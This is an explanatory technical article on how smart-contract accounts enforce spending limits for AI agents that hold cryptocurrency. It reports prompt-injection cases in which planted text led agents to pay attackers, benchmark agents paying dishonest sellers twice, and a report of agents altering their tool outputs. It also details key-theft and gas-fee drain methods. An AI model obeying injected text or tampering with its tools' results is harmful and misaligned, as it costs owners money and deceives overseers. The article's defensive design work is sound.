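# Smart-contract accounts with spending limits for AI agents

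## Accounts, keys and payments on Ethereum, and why an agent needs limits

A smart-contract account is a blockchain account controlled by code. Its owner can write spending rules into that code, such as a list of permitted recipients or a daily payment limit, and the account blocks any payment that breaks them. Owners can use these accounts to give money to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. For example, an agent that values companies may have to buy filings and share-price data. These accounts are mainly on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, and on compatible chains such as Base and Arbitrum, which run the same kind of program.

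### Accounts and transactions

*Ethereum accounts*, the network's own guide, describes two types of account. A key-controlled account, which the guide calls an externally owned account (EOA), has a pair of cryptographic keys. The account's address is derived from the public key, and the private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal digits long, is used to create signatures. A contract account is a program with an address and a balance. It has no private key, and only its code can move the balance.

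A smart account is an account whose code decides which operations are valid. It is usually a contract, but the EIP-7702 standard also lets an owner attach contract code to an existing key-controlled address.

Every change to the ledger starts with a transaction, which is a signed instruction from a key-controlled account. It contains a destination address, an amount of ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), a sequence number that prevents replay, and, optionally, call data, which tells a contract which function to run and with what arguments. Contracts cannot start a transaction. They run when a transaction reaches them, so a smart account needs a message from outside before it can pay anybody. The ERC-4337 standard defines a format for these messages, called the user operation.

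Computers called validators group transactions into blocks, which later become final. Changing a final block would take an attack costing many billions of dollars, according to the companion guide *Transactions*. In practice, a mistaken payment can't be recovered unless the recipient sends it back.

Computation on the network costs money and is measured in units of gas. *Gas and fees*, from the same set of guides, gives the example of a plain transfer of ether, which uses 21,000 units. At a price of 12 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), the sender pays 0.000252 ETH. The sender owes a fee even if the transaction fails. A contract can reject a transaction by reverting when its code meets a condition it does not accept. The network then undoes every change the transaction made, but still charges for the work done so far.

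### Tokens and approvals

Few people want an agent to pay suppliers in ether because its price fluctuates. The usual choice is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money. According to Circle's *USDC* page, $72.1 billion of its USDC stablecoin was in circulation on 10 August 2026, redeemable one for one for US dollars. Only institutions redeem directly with Circle, and everyone else uses exchanges and similar services.

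A USDC balance does not sit in the holder's account the way ether does. It is an entry in a table that the USDC contract keeps. Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015), in *ERC-20*, defined the standard functions of such token contracts, and the simplest is `transfer`, which takes a recipient and an amount. To pay a supplier 20 USDC, the payer therefore sends a transaction to the USDC contract, with zero ether attached and 68 bytes of call data:

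| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `a9059cbb` | Run the function `transfer` |
| 32 | The supplier's address, padded with zeros | Who receives the tokens |
| 32 | `1312d00`, padded with zeros | 20,000,000 millionths of a dollar |

When an agent pays a supplier in USDC, the transaction's destination is always the token contract, not the supplier, and its ether amount is always zero. A spending limit that checked only those two fields would treat a payment of 20 USDC the same as one of 10,000.

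The standard has a second way to move tokens, which is easier to overlook. With `approve`, a holder gives another address a token approval, which is permission to withdraw up to a given amount. The approved address can then call `transferFrom` repeatedly, sending tokens to any destination, until it has used up that amount. Exchanges and marketplaces rely on this. But the call to `approve` moves no tokens, so a cap that counts only transfers misses it, and the permission stays in the token contract until somebody uses it up or overwrites it. People often leave approvals in place after a single purchase, and Ethereum's *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20* proposes a fix for this. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a test suite of attacks on agents' wallets, including one in which the agent only grants an unlimited approval and the attacker withdraws the tokens later.

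### One key, the whole balance

Suppose an owner holds 10,000 USDC and wants an agent to buy market data with it. The agent may pay three named data suppliers, up to 20 USDC per payment and 100 USDC per day, for 30 days.

If the money sits in a key-controlled account and the agent has the key, the network can't enforce any of those conditions. It checks only that the signature is valid, that the sequence number is the next one and that the account can cover the cost. A transfer of 10,000 USDC to a stranger passes the same checks as a transfer of 5 USDC to a supplier. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, lists among the fixed constraints of such accounts that they have one private key and no custom logic for deciding what is valid. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares the private key with the access keys that web services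 issue. A service can restrict an access key to certain functions and cancel it later. A private key is a bearer asset, like cash, so an owner who wants to take back control has to move the money to another address before the other holder does.

The owner can limit losses without any new code by leaving only a day's money in the agent's account and topping it up every morning. But this takes the owner's attention every day, and it doesn't restrict who the agent can pay. The next case illustrates another way it fails.

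### Error, manipulation and theft

A spending limit has to work when the agent makes a mistake, when someone persuades it to make a bad payment, and when a thief has its key.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving an agent a wallet with $50,000 in it on Solana, a different blockchain, though the mistake that followed didn't depend on the chain. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of a certain token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money on Twitter. Then an overlong tool name crashed its session. In the new session, the agent could read the old conversations but had lost the information that the wallet already held a large stock of that token, a gift from the stranger who had created it. The agent bought about $300 worth, checked the balance only afterwards, assumed that all 52 million tokens it saw came from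 the purchase, and sent them all, worth roughly $450,000. Nobody had attacked it. The loss was nine times what the owner had put in, because other people can pay into an account too, so keeping the balance small is a poor substitute for a spending cap.

Smaller errors are routine. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and real USDC. Of the 648 runs where arithmetic or budgeting was the main difficulty, 68 failed, counting failures of every kind.

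An attacker can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text where the model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Ghosh points out that this text can be in an email, a token's description or the output of a price-quoting tool. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Morse code message on X led two AI agents to send an attacker tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

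A dishonest seller can sometimes get an agent to pay twice just by asking. When sellers in Chen and colleagues' benchmark requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, and GPT-6 Luna passed two.

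Using a better model helps a great deal but does not remove the need for limits. Three of the 12 models passed 79 of their 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. But each model attempted each task only once, for sums of a few cents, and an attacker who could gain $150,000 can try many times. A better model also does not protect against theft.

Criminals already make a business of stealing keys from agents' machines. Many agent platforms let users install add-ons, often called skills, that teach the agent new tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills in the repository for one such platform, OpenClaw. They posed as trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that stole wallet private keys and other secrets. One publisher's skills had nearly 7,000 downloads.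 *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that some of the 83 malicious skills it studied watch the clipboard for keys as the user copies them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, describes the risk that an attacker uses injected text to make an agent reveal a key it holds. The agent's behaviour no longer matters once a thief has the key, because the thief can sign transactions on another computer and the agent may never detect them.

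### Where the rule sits

The easiest place to put the data-buying rules is the prompt, for example "never pay more than 20 USDC, and only these three suppliers", but the model will only usually follow them. The rules are one piece of text among many that influence the model's output, and an attacker's message is another. An agent can also break a rule by mistake if it has the wrong figure for its own balance, as the one on Solana did.

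*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparable test that used refunds instead of purchases. A support agent whose role allowed refunds of up to $500 received a request for $1,200. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Two set-ups that split the work among several agents handled the request correctly in 57 and 54 of 60 trials, but they relied on the models' judgement alone, and no software would have blocked a $1,200 refund. When software outside the model enforced the $500 limit, no larger refund went through in any of 60 trials. One model attempted one, and the software blocked the call.

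A spending rule in the agent's own code, the ordinary program around the model, works better than one in a prompt. *APEX* (2026), a payment layer with budget rules for agents that buy access to web services, cut total spending by 27.3 per cent compared with the same layer without the rules. Such a check stops a buggy agent and much manipulation, because injected text can mislead a model but cannot by itself change the code. But many agents can run commands and edit files on the machine where the check runs, so they may be able to alter it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a break-in by AI agents at the Hugging Face platform, which found that the agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. An agent that can reach the key can also sign payments without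 going through the check. So can a thief who has the key, because signing doesn't require running the agent's program.

The rule can instead be put in the account itself, a contract that holds the 10,000 USDC. The owner keeps the owner key, which can change the rules, and gives the agent only a session key, which the account accepts within stated rules. The network's computers run the account's code for every request, so there is no local copy for an agent or an intruder to edit. The account refuses the request if the agent mistakenly tries to send the whole balance or if a deceptive message persuades it to pay a stranger. The account doesn't need to detect the deception, because it only has to check the address against a list of allowed addresses. A thief with the session key faces the same list and caps. Algithami calls this benefit "bounded loss under compromise", and the bound does not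 depend on the agent's software being intact.

The bound for the data-buying agent is roughly 100 USDC a day, or 3,000 over the 30 days, if the daily cap works as its wording suggests. With the ordinary key, it was 10,000 in a single transaction. The capped figures also assume that the account offers no way around the rules. Ghosh excludes from the guarantee any agent that holds a key to the wallet's unguarded functions, which includes an agent whose machine stores the owner key.

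Some bad payments fall within the limits. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller a tenth of a cent for a filing sheet it had already bought from them. Total spending stayed well inside the budget, and a per-payment cap, a daily cap and a list of approved suppliers would all have allowed the payment. Hua and colleagues separate objective rules, such as a ban on paying a certain account number, from subjective ones, such as a ban on paying people the user dislikes. A contract can check only what its owner has stated as objective rules. "Do not buy the same thing twice" lies somewhere in between, since a contract would need information about what each payment was for.

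Algithami warns that once the account enforces the policy, the main danger moves to the policy itself. A permitted contract may have a function that nobody considered, or the code that checks the rules may have a bug. Before trusting such an account with 10,000 USDC, an owner therefore needs to know which limits the rules can express and how well they hold when an agent, a seller or a thief tries to get around them.

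## How an ERC-4337 account checks an operation before money moves

The smart account that holds the 10,000 USDC must check every payment request before any money moves. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* standard defines how this works, and it needed no change to the Ethereum protocol because it uses ordinary contracts and servers. The agent's software writes the request as a user operation and sends it to a server called a bundler. The bundler puts it, often with other people's operations, into an ordinary transaction addressed to the EntryPoint, a contract that many smart accounts share. The EntryPoint calls the account's checking function and makes the payment only if the check passes.

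### One payment of 20 USDC

Say the agent is buying a filing from one of its three approved suppliers. These fields of the user operation matter for a spending limit:

| Field | Content in this payment |
|---|---|
| `sender` | The smart account's address |
| `nonce` | A number that prevents replay |
| `callData` | An instruction to call the USDC contract's `transfer` function, with the supplier's address and the amount |
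| `verificationGasLimit`, `callGasLimit` | The most gas that validation and execution may use |
| `preVerificationGas` | Extra gas, paid to the bundler for its overhead |
| `maxFeePerGas`, `maxPriorityFeePerGas` | The highest price per unit of gas, and the highest tip within it |
| `paymaster` | Empty, or a contract that pays for the gas |
| `signature` | The session key's signature |

The standard lets each account's code define what counts as a valid signature, so a smart account can accept a session key. The agent uses this key to sign a hash of the operation's other fields, the EntryPoint's address and the chain ID. The signature is therefore invalid if anyone changes the amount or replays the request on another network. The nonce consists of a 192-bit key and a 64-bit counter, and each nonce key has its own sequence. An owner can put administrative commands in a separate sequence so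 that a stuck payment by the agent does not delay them.

Before accepting the operation, the bundler runs the validation on its own machine and drops the operation if validation fails. It repeats the validation when it builds a bundle, then validates the whole bundle. The owner pays nothing for an operation refused at this stage, and the agent gets an error code. *ERC-7769*, Ethereum's standard interface to bundlers, defines one code for validation that breaks the bundlers' rules and another for an operation whose permitted time has expired or will soon expire.

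The bundler then calls the EntryPoint's `handleOps` function with the list of operations and a `beneficiary`, the address that collects the fees. The EntryPoint goes through the list twice.

In the first pass, called the validation phase, the EntryPoint calculates the highest fee each operation could incur and calls `validateUserOp` on the account. The account must confirm that the caller is an EntryPoint it accepts, check the signature, and top up its deposit with the EntryPoint if the deposit would not cover that fee. The account can also check the owner's policy at this stage. For this payment, it would confirm that the call goes to the USDC contract's `transfer` function, that the recipient is on the list, and that the amount is at most 20 USDC (20,000,000 in the contract's units). The account returns a single number that encodes the result of the signature check and two timestamps, `validAfter`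 and `validUntil`.

In the second pass, the execution phase, the EntryPoint sends the call data to the account, which calls the USDC contract to transfer 20 USDC to the supplier. The EntryPoint refunds most of the unused gas and pays the collected fees to the beneficiary after it has run every operation.

An account that checks policies during execution may need to identify which key signed the operation, since the owner and the agent have different limits. The call data alone does not show this, so the standard has an optional function, `executeUserOp`, that lets the EntryPoint pass the account the complete operation and its hash.

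The order of the two passes matters for any cap on a total. Suppose the agent has spent 80 of its 100 USDC for the day, and the account reads that total during validation but adds to it only during execution. Two payments of 20 USDC in the same bundle both pass validation, because the recorded total is still 80 at each check. Executing both brings the day's spending to 120, and ten such payments would bring it to 280. Under the standard, bundlers should include only one operation per ordinary account in a bundle, but a thief with the session key can run a bundler that ignores this rule. The account therefore has to check and update the total in the same phase.

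The EntryPoint charges gas to the account's deposit unless the operation names a paymaster. If it names one, the EntryPoint also calls the paymaster's checking function, `validatePaymasterUserOp`, and charges the paymaster's deposit instead. A company can use a paymaster to cover its agents' gas, so their accounts need no ether. Other paymasters collect a token such as USDC from the account in return. The paymaster is still charged for gas if the agent's payment fails.

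These checks depend on the EntryPoint, because an account carries out whatever the EntryPoint sends it in the execution phase. The standard calls for an audit and formal verification (a mathematical proof about the code) to show that the EntryPoint never executes an operation that the account has not approved. Concentrating the risk in one contract leaves less code to get right in each account, but a fault in the EntryPoint could affect every account that relies on it.

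### What validation may read

A bundler pays the gas for `handleOps` and is reimbursed by the accounts. If an operation passes validation on the bundler's machine but then fails it on the chain, the bundler isn't reimbursed for that work. Ordinary transactions rarely cause this problem because only another fee-paying transaction from the same account can invalidate a pending one. But a smart account's validation can run almost any code. For example, a thousand accounts could all accept operations only while the block number is 12345, and all of those operations would become invalid one block later.

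ERC-7562, a companion standard from Ethereum, restricts what validation code may do so that one cheap change can't invalidate a mass of waiting operations. Changing a single stored value costs at least 5,000 gas. If a node can process 2,000 invalid operations per block, and each of them requires a change of its own, an attacker has to spend 10 million gas per block to keep the node busy. These are the effects on spending policies:

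| What the policy needs | In validation | In execution |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient and amount in the call data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lists and counters in the account's own storage | Allowed | Allowed |
| The clock or the block number | Banned | Allowed |
| The account's ether balance | Only if the account has a stake | Allowed |
| The account's own entry in a token contract | Allowed, if the contract reads nothing else | Allowed |
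| A price stored in another contract | Banned for the account | Allowed |

A stake is a locked sum, roughly $1,000 in the chain's currency, that its holder can withdraw only after a delay of at least a day. The stake makes it expensive to return under a new address after bundlers have banned the old one, though nobody confiscates the money. A paymaster with a stake may also read other contracts' storage during validation, so it can look up an exchange rate when the account can't.

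Validation can check the account's token balance for some tokens but not others. ERC-7562 lets validation read storage slots whose position a contract derives from the account's address, and token contracts usually store balances this way. However, a token contract that looks up a shared setting before returning a balance, such as the address of its current code, would break the rule.

Bundlers enforce these rules off the chain, and neither the Ethereum protocol nor the EntryPoint checks them. An account that reads the current time during validation therefore still works if its owner finds or runs a bundler that accepts its operations. Groups of bundlers can also agree on looser rules and exchange operations in an alternative mempool, a separate pool of waiting requests. Alchemy, a company that runs bundlers, still describes the shared pool as "future" in its help pages, so for now an agent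 may depend on one provider's settings.

These rules can block an owner's legitimate policies, but they can't protect the owner's money, because a thief can bypass them with a private bundler. Every check that protects the money therefore has to be in the account's code and hold even when the bundler is hostile.

Policies that depend on a price or an ether balance therefore generally go in the execution phase. For example, if the agent may swap tokens only at a fair market rate, the account accepts the operation in validation, reads the rate in execution and reverts if the rate is unfair. No tokens move, but the account still pays for gas, and anyone who can sign with the session key can make it pay repeatedly. It is better to check recipients and amounts in validation, where a refusal costs the account nothing.

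### A daily cap without a clock

Validation code is not allowed to read the current time, but it can return `validAfter` and `validUntil`, which the EntryPoint checks against the current time. A session key's 30-day expiry works this way, and a daily cap can use the same fields with one extra step.

Number the days from 1 January 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks, so that 1 December 2026 is day 20,788. The agent writes the day number into a field that its signature covers, for instance the key part of the nonce. The account then does the following in `validateUserOp`:

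1. It looks up the total for day 20,788 in its own storage and finds 60 USDC.
2. It adds the 20 USDC in the call data, confirms that 80 is no more than 100, and stores the new total.
3. It returns a `validAfter` of 20,788 × 86,400 = 1,796,083,200, the second at which the day begins, and a `validUntil` of 1,796,169,599, the last second of the day.

The EntryPoint rejects the operation if the current time falls outside this window. An agent that has used up its allowance might write tomorrow's number to get another 100 USDC, but tomorrow's window has not opened yet. The rejection also undoes the change to the stored total.

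This makes a fixed window that resets at midnight UTC. A rolling window needs the time of each earlier payment, but here the account knows only the day. In November 2025, the developer drortirosh announced in *ERC-4337 Version v0.9* that accounts can also state the window in block numbers, which would suit a cap per thousand blocks.

If an account adds a payment to its spending total during validation, the amount still counts if the payment then fails. Execution reverts separately, so when the USDC transfer fails, the EntryPoint undoes the transfer but not the earlier update to the total. Five failed payments of 20 USDC would use up the day's allowance without any supplier being paid, and an agent could cause this by setting `callGasLimit` too low on each one. The owner's USDC is safe, but the agent can't buy anything until midnight.

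If an account keeps the total in the execution phase instead, a failed payment also undoes its own entry, so the total stays accurate, but every over-limit request costs gas. When the agent's key might be stolen, checking in validation is usually better, because a blocked purchase does less harm than a steady drain of fees.

### Modules, and which of them can hold a limit

Owners can add such rules without replacing the account. ERC-7579 is a standard for accounts built from modules, which are contracts that an owner can install and remove. The standard defines four main types of module. A validator checks user operations in the validation phase. An executor can have the account make calls without a new user operation, for instance to send a scheduled payment. A hook runs before and after the account executes a call. A fallback handler supplies functions that the account's own code lacks.

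A validator is the natural place for the list of suppliers and the daily total above, but it controls only the operations that go through it. An account can have several validators, typically one for the owner key and one for session keys, and the 100 USDC cap in the session-key validator has no effect on an operation that the owner's validator approves. The account's code has to ensure that a session key can't satisfy the owner's validator. The policy also has to block calls from the agent to the account's own `installModule` function. Otherwise the agent, or someone who has deceived it, could install a validator with no limits.

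An executor can limit its own payments, but it bypasses other policies because its calls never reach `validateUserOp`. An owner who installs a subscription executor alongside a validator with a 100 USDC limit has two spending channels with separate limits.

Hooks can cover both channels if the account runs them for both. A hook can record the USDC balance before a call, compare it afterwards and revert if more than 20 USDC has gone, regardless of the call data. It can also read the current time. As with every check in the execution phase, a refused call still costs gas. A balance comparison also misses a token approval, because an approval moves no tokens when it is granted. A fallback handler runs only when a caller asks for a function the account doesn't have, so it can't enforce a limit on the account's other functions.

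### Gas as a way out of the account

Checking a user operation takes more gas than checking an ordinary transaction. When a key-controlled account sends USDC, the transaction uses Ethereum's basic 21,000 units of gas plus the gas for the token contract's work. A user operation needs the same gas for the token contract, but public bundlers require a `preVerificationGas` of at least 50,000 units, plus gas for the operation's call data, instead of the 21,000. The account's validation code may use up to 500,000 more.

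*Ethereum's EIP-8141 Would Let You Pay Gas Fees in Stablecoins* (Daodu, 2026) gives the price of ether on 7 September 2026 as $2,484. At that price and 12 gwei per unit of gas, the additional 29,000 units would cost 86 cents, or about 4 per cent of a 20 USDC payment. Validation code that used its full 500,000 units would cost $14.90. These amounts are calculated from the bundlers' minimum and maximum, not measured, but they show why agents that make small payments need cheaper networks. A layer-2 network processes transactions itself and records them on Ethereum in compressed form. If gas there costs 0.01 gwei per unit, the additional 29,000 units would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though the bundler may also charge for publishing the data.

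The fee fields are a bigger danger than the ordinary gas bill. The session key signs them with the rest of the operation, and the standard sets no maximum for `preVerificationGas` or for the price per unit of gas. A thief who has the key can sign a valid payment of one cent to an approved supplier, with `preVerificationGas` set to 1,000,000 and both price fields set to 500 gwei. The account then owes at least 0.5 ETH, or $1,242. The thief submits the operation through a private bundler, names their own address as the beneficiary, and keeps what is left after paying the network's real charge for the transaction. The supplier list, the 20 USDC cap and the daily cap don't prevent this theft, even when they work as written.

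The loss can't exceed the ether in the account and in its deposit with the EntryPoint, so it helps to keep little there. But a paymaster that pays in ether and bills the account in USDC could turn an inflated fee into an inflated USDC charge, which it collects through a token approval rather than through the payment that the policy checked. A policy should therefore fix which paymaster the agent may use and how much that paymaster may collect.

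An agent can also waste gas by accident. If an operation leaves at least 40,000 units of its `callGasLimit` unused, the EntryPoint charges for 10 per cent of the unused amount, to discourage accounts from reserving more gas than they need. An agent that reserves 1,000,000 units and uses 60,000 pays for an extra 94,000 units, about $2.80 at the prices above.

The account can cap gas costs during validation because the user operation contains all the numbers it needs. It adds the gas limits and `preVerificationGas`, then multiplies the sum by `maxFeePerGas`. With 150,000 units for validation, 100,000 for execution and 60,000 for the bundler, at up to 30 gwei per unit, the worst case is 0.0093 ETH, or $23.10. An owner might set a maximum of 0.01 ETH per operation. The thief could still send repeated operations, so the account also needs a daily gas total that works like the USDC total. It should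 also refuse any agent call to the EntryPoint's `withdrawTo` function, which sends the account's deposit to any address the caller chooses.

### Building account abstraction into the protocol

Account abstraction means letting an account's code decide what counts as a valid transaction. ERC-4337 adds it on top of Ethereum, and developers now plan to build it into the protocol. In April, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) listed it only as work to accompany the main feature of Hegotá, a future upgrade. Daodu reports that on 27 August core developers scheduled a specific proposal, EIP-8141, for that upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) rated the proposal "must ship" on 7 September, meaning that its developers would delay the upgrade rather than drop the proposal. EIP-8141 is still a draft. Hegotá is targeted for the second quarter of 2027 but has no activation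 date, and another upgrade, Glamsterdam, has to come first.

*EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026) divides a transaction into up to 64 steps called frames. A verify frame runs the account's validation code, and later sender frames make the payments. The design needs no bundler or EntryPoint contract. *Hegota Headliner Proposal*, which Felix Lange and the developer lightclient champion, lists spending limits among the benefits.

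Those limits will need a different design. A verify frame can read storage but can't write to it, so the account can't update a daily total there. Once the account has approved, the protocol makes the calls in the sender frames directly, without running the account's code. *ERC-8286* (Mishra, Gomes and Forshtat, 2026), a draft that adapts ERC-7579 modules to frames, therefore requires the validator to inspect every sender frame before it approves. This inspection is enough to enforce a supplier list or a per-payment cap.

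To enforce a daily cap, a contract must record how much the account has spent that day. The validator could require the transaction to include a call to a counter contract, with the call and the payment succeeding or failing together. The counter would add the 20 USDC payment to the day's total and revert if the total passed 100 USDC. Alternatively, the payment can go through the account's own `execute` function, where hooks still run. Either way, the account pays gas even when a payment is refused, as it does for execution-phase checks today.

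The day-number method doesn't carry over either, because under the public mempool rules a verify frame can check that a deadline has not passed but not that a start time has arrived. An agent could claim tomorrow's allowance today unless the counter read the clock during execution.

Frame transactions make gas caps simpler because one field sets the highest total fee, and validation code can read it. The tip goes to the block producer, so a thief can no longer just name an address to collect it, although they could still waste the account's ether. A companion proposal, EIP-7906, would let a transaction check its own results before they become permanent. The Ethereum Foundation expects it to ship in the same upgrade and says it would prevent some wallet drains.

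Base is planning a different design for its own network. Base says its new transaction type would have nodes check a standard signature, the nonce, the balance and a time window without running the account's code. This makes validation predictable and means it requires little computation, but an owner's spending rules could not be part of validation and would have to come from elsewhere. A separate draft, *EIP-8130* (Hunter, 2025), proposes a shared on-chain register in which an account lists the keys that may act for it, each with a scope, an expiry date and an optional policy. Base has not set an activation date for the new transaction type.

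## How EIP-7702 adds account code to an existing address, and what the old key can still do

An account deployed as a contract has its own address, so an owner whose 10,000 USDC sits at an ordinary key-controlled address would have to move the money there first. Since May 2025, Ethereum has supported *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), which defines a type of transaction that attaches a contract's code to an existing address, so the money can stay where it is. One intended use is giving out keys with narrow permissions, such as spending up to 1 per cent of the balance per day.

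### From a signature to a pointer

The owner first uses the address's private key to sign an authorization tuple, a short list of values:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `chain_id` | The number of one chain, or 0 for all chains |
| `address` | The contract whose code the account will run |
| `nonce` | The account's current sequence number |
| `y_parity`, `r`, `s` | The signature |

The tuple doesn't contain the owner's address, because the network's computers can work it out from the signature. Anyone can put the tuple into a transaction and pay the gas. Each tuple uses 25,000 units of gas, with up to half refunded if the account already exists. One transaction can include tuples from many accounts.

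Before making the transaction's call, the network checks each tuple. The tuple's chain ID must be 0 or the network's own, the account must have no code except perhaps an earlier pointer, and the tuple's nonce must match the account's. The network skips a tuple that fails and continues with the next. If the tuple passes, the network writes a 23-byte pointer, called the code delegation, into the account's code field. The pointer consists of the marker `0xef0100` followed by the contract's 20-byte address. The network also raises the account's nonce by one, so nobody can use the same tuple again on that chain.

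From then on, any call to the owner's address runs the contract's code using the account's own storage and balance. When that code calls the USDC contract, the owner's address is the caller. Thousands of accounts can share one contract while each keeps its own supplier list and daily total. The contract can be an existing ERC-4337 account, and the EntryPoint can then send it user operations as usual.

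In the final version of EIP-7702, the pointer to the contract code stays until the original key signs another tuple. A tuple with a different contract address replaces the pointer, and one with the zero address removes it. Many descriptions get this duration wrong. For example, Verichains' *EIP-7702*, a post on a security company's blog, describes users attaching code "for a single transaction". The first draft did clear the code when the transaction ended, but the designers changed this because they expected people to use temporary code for one-off scripts instead of adopting full smart accounts.

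### Why the old key bypasses every limit

The attached code runs only when something calls the account. The original private key can still send ordinary transactions from the address, and these go straight to their destination without running the code. Ethereum normally rejects transactions from an address that holds code, but EIP-7702 makes an exception when that code is a pointer to a contract.

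Even if the attached code enforces the data-buying rules, anyone with the original key can still send all 10,000 USDC to a stranger in a plain transaction, which doesn't run that code. They can also point the account at code that has no limits. With some tokens, such as DAI, they can sign a permit, an off-chain message that the token contract accepts as a token approval, and someone else can then withdraw the tokens. Attaching a contract that requires two signatures doesn't stop the key's holder from acting alone.

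The agent must therefore hold a session key and never the original key. If the agent already has a wallet and the owner attaches a policy contract to its address, the agent's machine still contains the original key, and a deceived agent or a thief can spend everything as before. Deleting the key helps only if nobody has copied it, since an owner can't change the private key of an existing address. It is safer to create a new address, keep its key away from the agent, and move the money there before attaching the code.

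An account deployed as a contract has no private key of its own, which changes what its code can guarantee:

| | Code attached to an existing address | Account deployed as a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Payments outside the policy | The original key can always make them | Only the code can permit them |
| Theft of the owner key | The owner must move the money before the thief does | The code can let the owner replace the key |
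| Two people must approve a rule change | The original key can ignore this rule | The code can enforce it |
| A bug that blocks all payments | The original key can still move the money | The money may be stuck |

The last row describes an advantage of EIP-7702. It gives one person who keeps the original key offline a useful fallback in an emergency. A company that wants to prevent any single employee from emptying the account should deploy a contract instead.

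### Attaching the code safely

When a developer deploys a contract, setup code can run in the same step and record who owns it. EIP-7702 writes only a pointer to the contract's code, so the account needs a separate setup call. An attacker who sees the owner's pending transaction can copy the signed authorization tuple into their own transaction and add a setup call that makes the attacker the owner. To prevent this, the contract should accept setup data only if the original key has signed it. Some contracts instead accept setup calls only from the EntryPoint.

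A failed transaction can also leave the account with code attached but no spending cap. If the owner attaches the code and sets the 100 USDC cap in one transaction, and the second step reverts, the network undoes the settings but keeps the pointer to the code. The owner should check the account's settings before giving the agent a key.

Switching to another contract carries a different risk, because the account's storage stays as it was. Suppose the old contract stored a session key's expiry time in the slot where the new one reads the daily cap. Midnight UTC at the start of 1 December 2026 is stored as 1,796,083,200, which the new contract would read as a cap of about 1,796 USDC. ERC-7201, a storage standard, reduces this risk by having each contract derive its storage position from a unique name. If there is any doubt about an earlier contract, EIP-7702 recommends clearing the storage first,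 which takes a special contract because the protocol has no command for it. Old session keys can also remain in storage, so they may work again if the owner removes the pointer and later reattaches the same contract.

A tuple with chain ID 0 is valid on every compatible chain where the account's nonce matches. A new address has a nonce of zero everywhere, so a stranger could copy the tuple from Ethereum and submit it on Base, where the same contract address might hold different code. The owner should name one chain unless the contract's deployment method guarantees the same code at that address on every chain. Removing the pointer on one chain leaves it in place on the others.

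The contract may accept signatures that don't cover every field of a request. If a signature leaves out the nonce, anyone can resubmit a signed payment of 20 USDC until the day's allowance is gone. If it leaves out the destination and call data, they can substitute another call. The signature should also cover the ether amount and the gas, or whoever submits the request could supply too little gas and make it fail. ERC-4337's signed hash includes all of these, so the danger is mainly in contracts that use a custom request format.

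The protocol does not protect an owner who attaches a malicious contract, because the code gets unrestricted access to the account. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang et al., 2025) showed in controlled experiments that an attacker could take over an account and drain it after tricking the owner into signing once. The malicious code could run when the victim used the account, when the attacker called it, or when another contract did. Under the standard, wallets should not let websites ask users for authorizations to attach code, and wallet developers should choose and audit the contracts themselves.

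### What people have attached since May 2025

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Swept My ETH?*, found 6,680,498 valid code delegations on Ethereum from May 2025 to February 2026, made by about 1.85 million accounts. Of these delegations, 69.88 per cent pointed to sweepers, contracts that forward incoming ether to an attacker. Seven of the ten most used contracts were sweepers, and the most popular one had 1.28 million delegations. The other three belonged to the wallets MetaMask, Ambire and Trust Wallet.

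To identify sweepers, the team looked for plain ether payments to accounts whose attached code immediately sent ether on to a third address. They found 20,443 such transactions, involving 508 contracts. Three experts read the decompiled code of all 508 and agreed that each was malicious. The team then counted every code delegation to those contracts. This method misses contracts that steal only tokens and any that have not yet redirected a payment.

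The 70 per cent figure is a share of code delegations, and attackers often target the same account repeatedly. About a third of the accounts, 607,694 in all, had pointed to a sweeper at some time. One account, whose private key is public, made 98,559 code delegations in ten months as thieves competed for the ether that people sent to it. More than half of all code delegations in the study date from October 2025, when attackers attached sweepers in large batches.

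Stolen keys explain much of this. Another research group had listed 4,189 addresses with leaked keys, and Li and colleagues found that attackers had attached sweepers to 4,081 of them. After 83.5 per cent of malicious code delegations, the account's next pointer was again to a sweeper. Removing the pointer does little good once the key has leaked, because the thief can sign another authorization tuple. These figures mainly show what thieves do with a private key, and don't show that reputable wallet contracts are unsafe. The thefts were fairly small, totalling 122.98 ETH from 5,745 accounts, and attackers spent up to 48.61 ETH on deploying and attaching the contracts.

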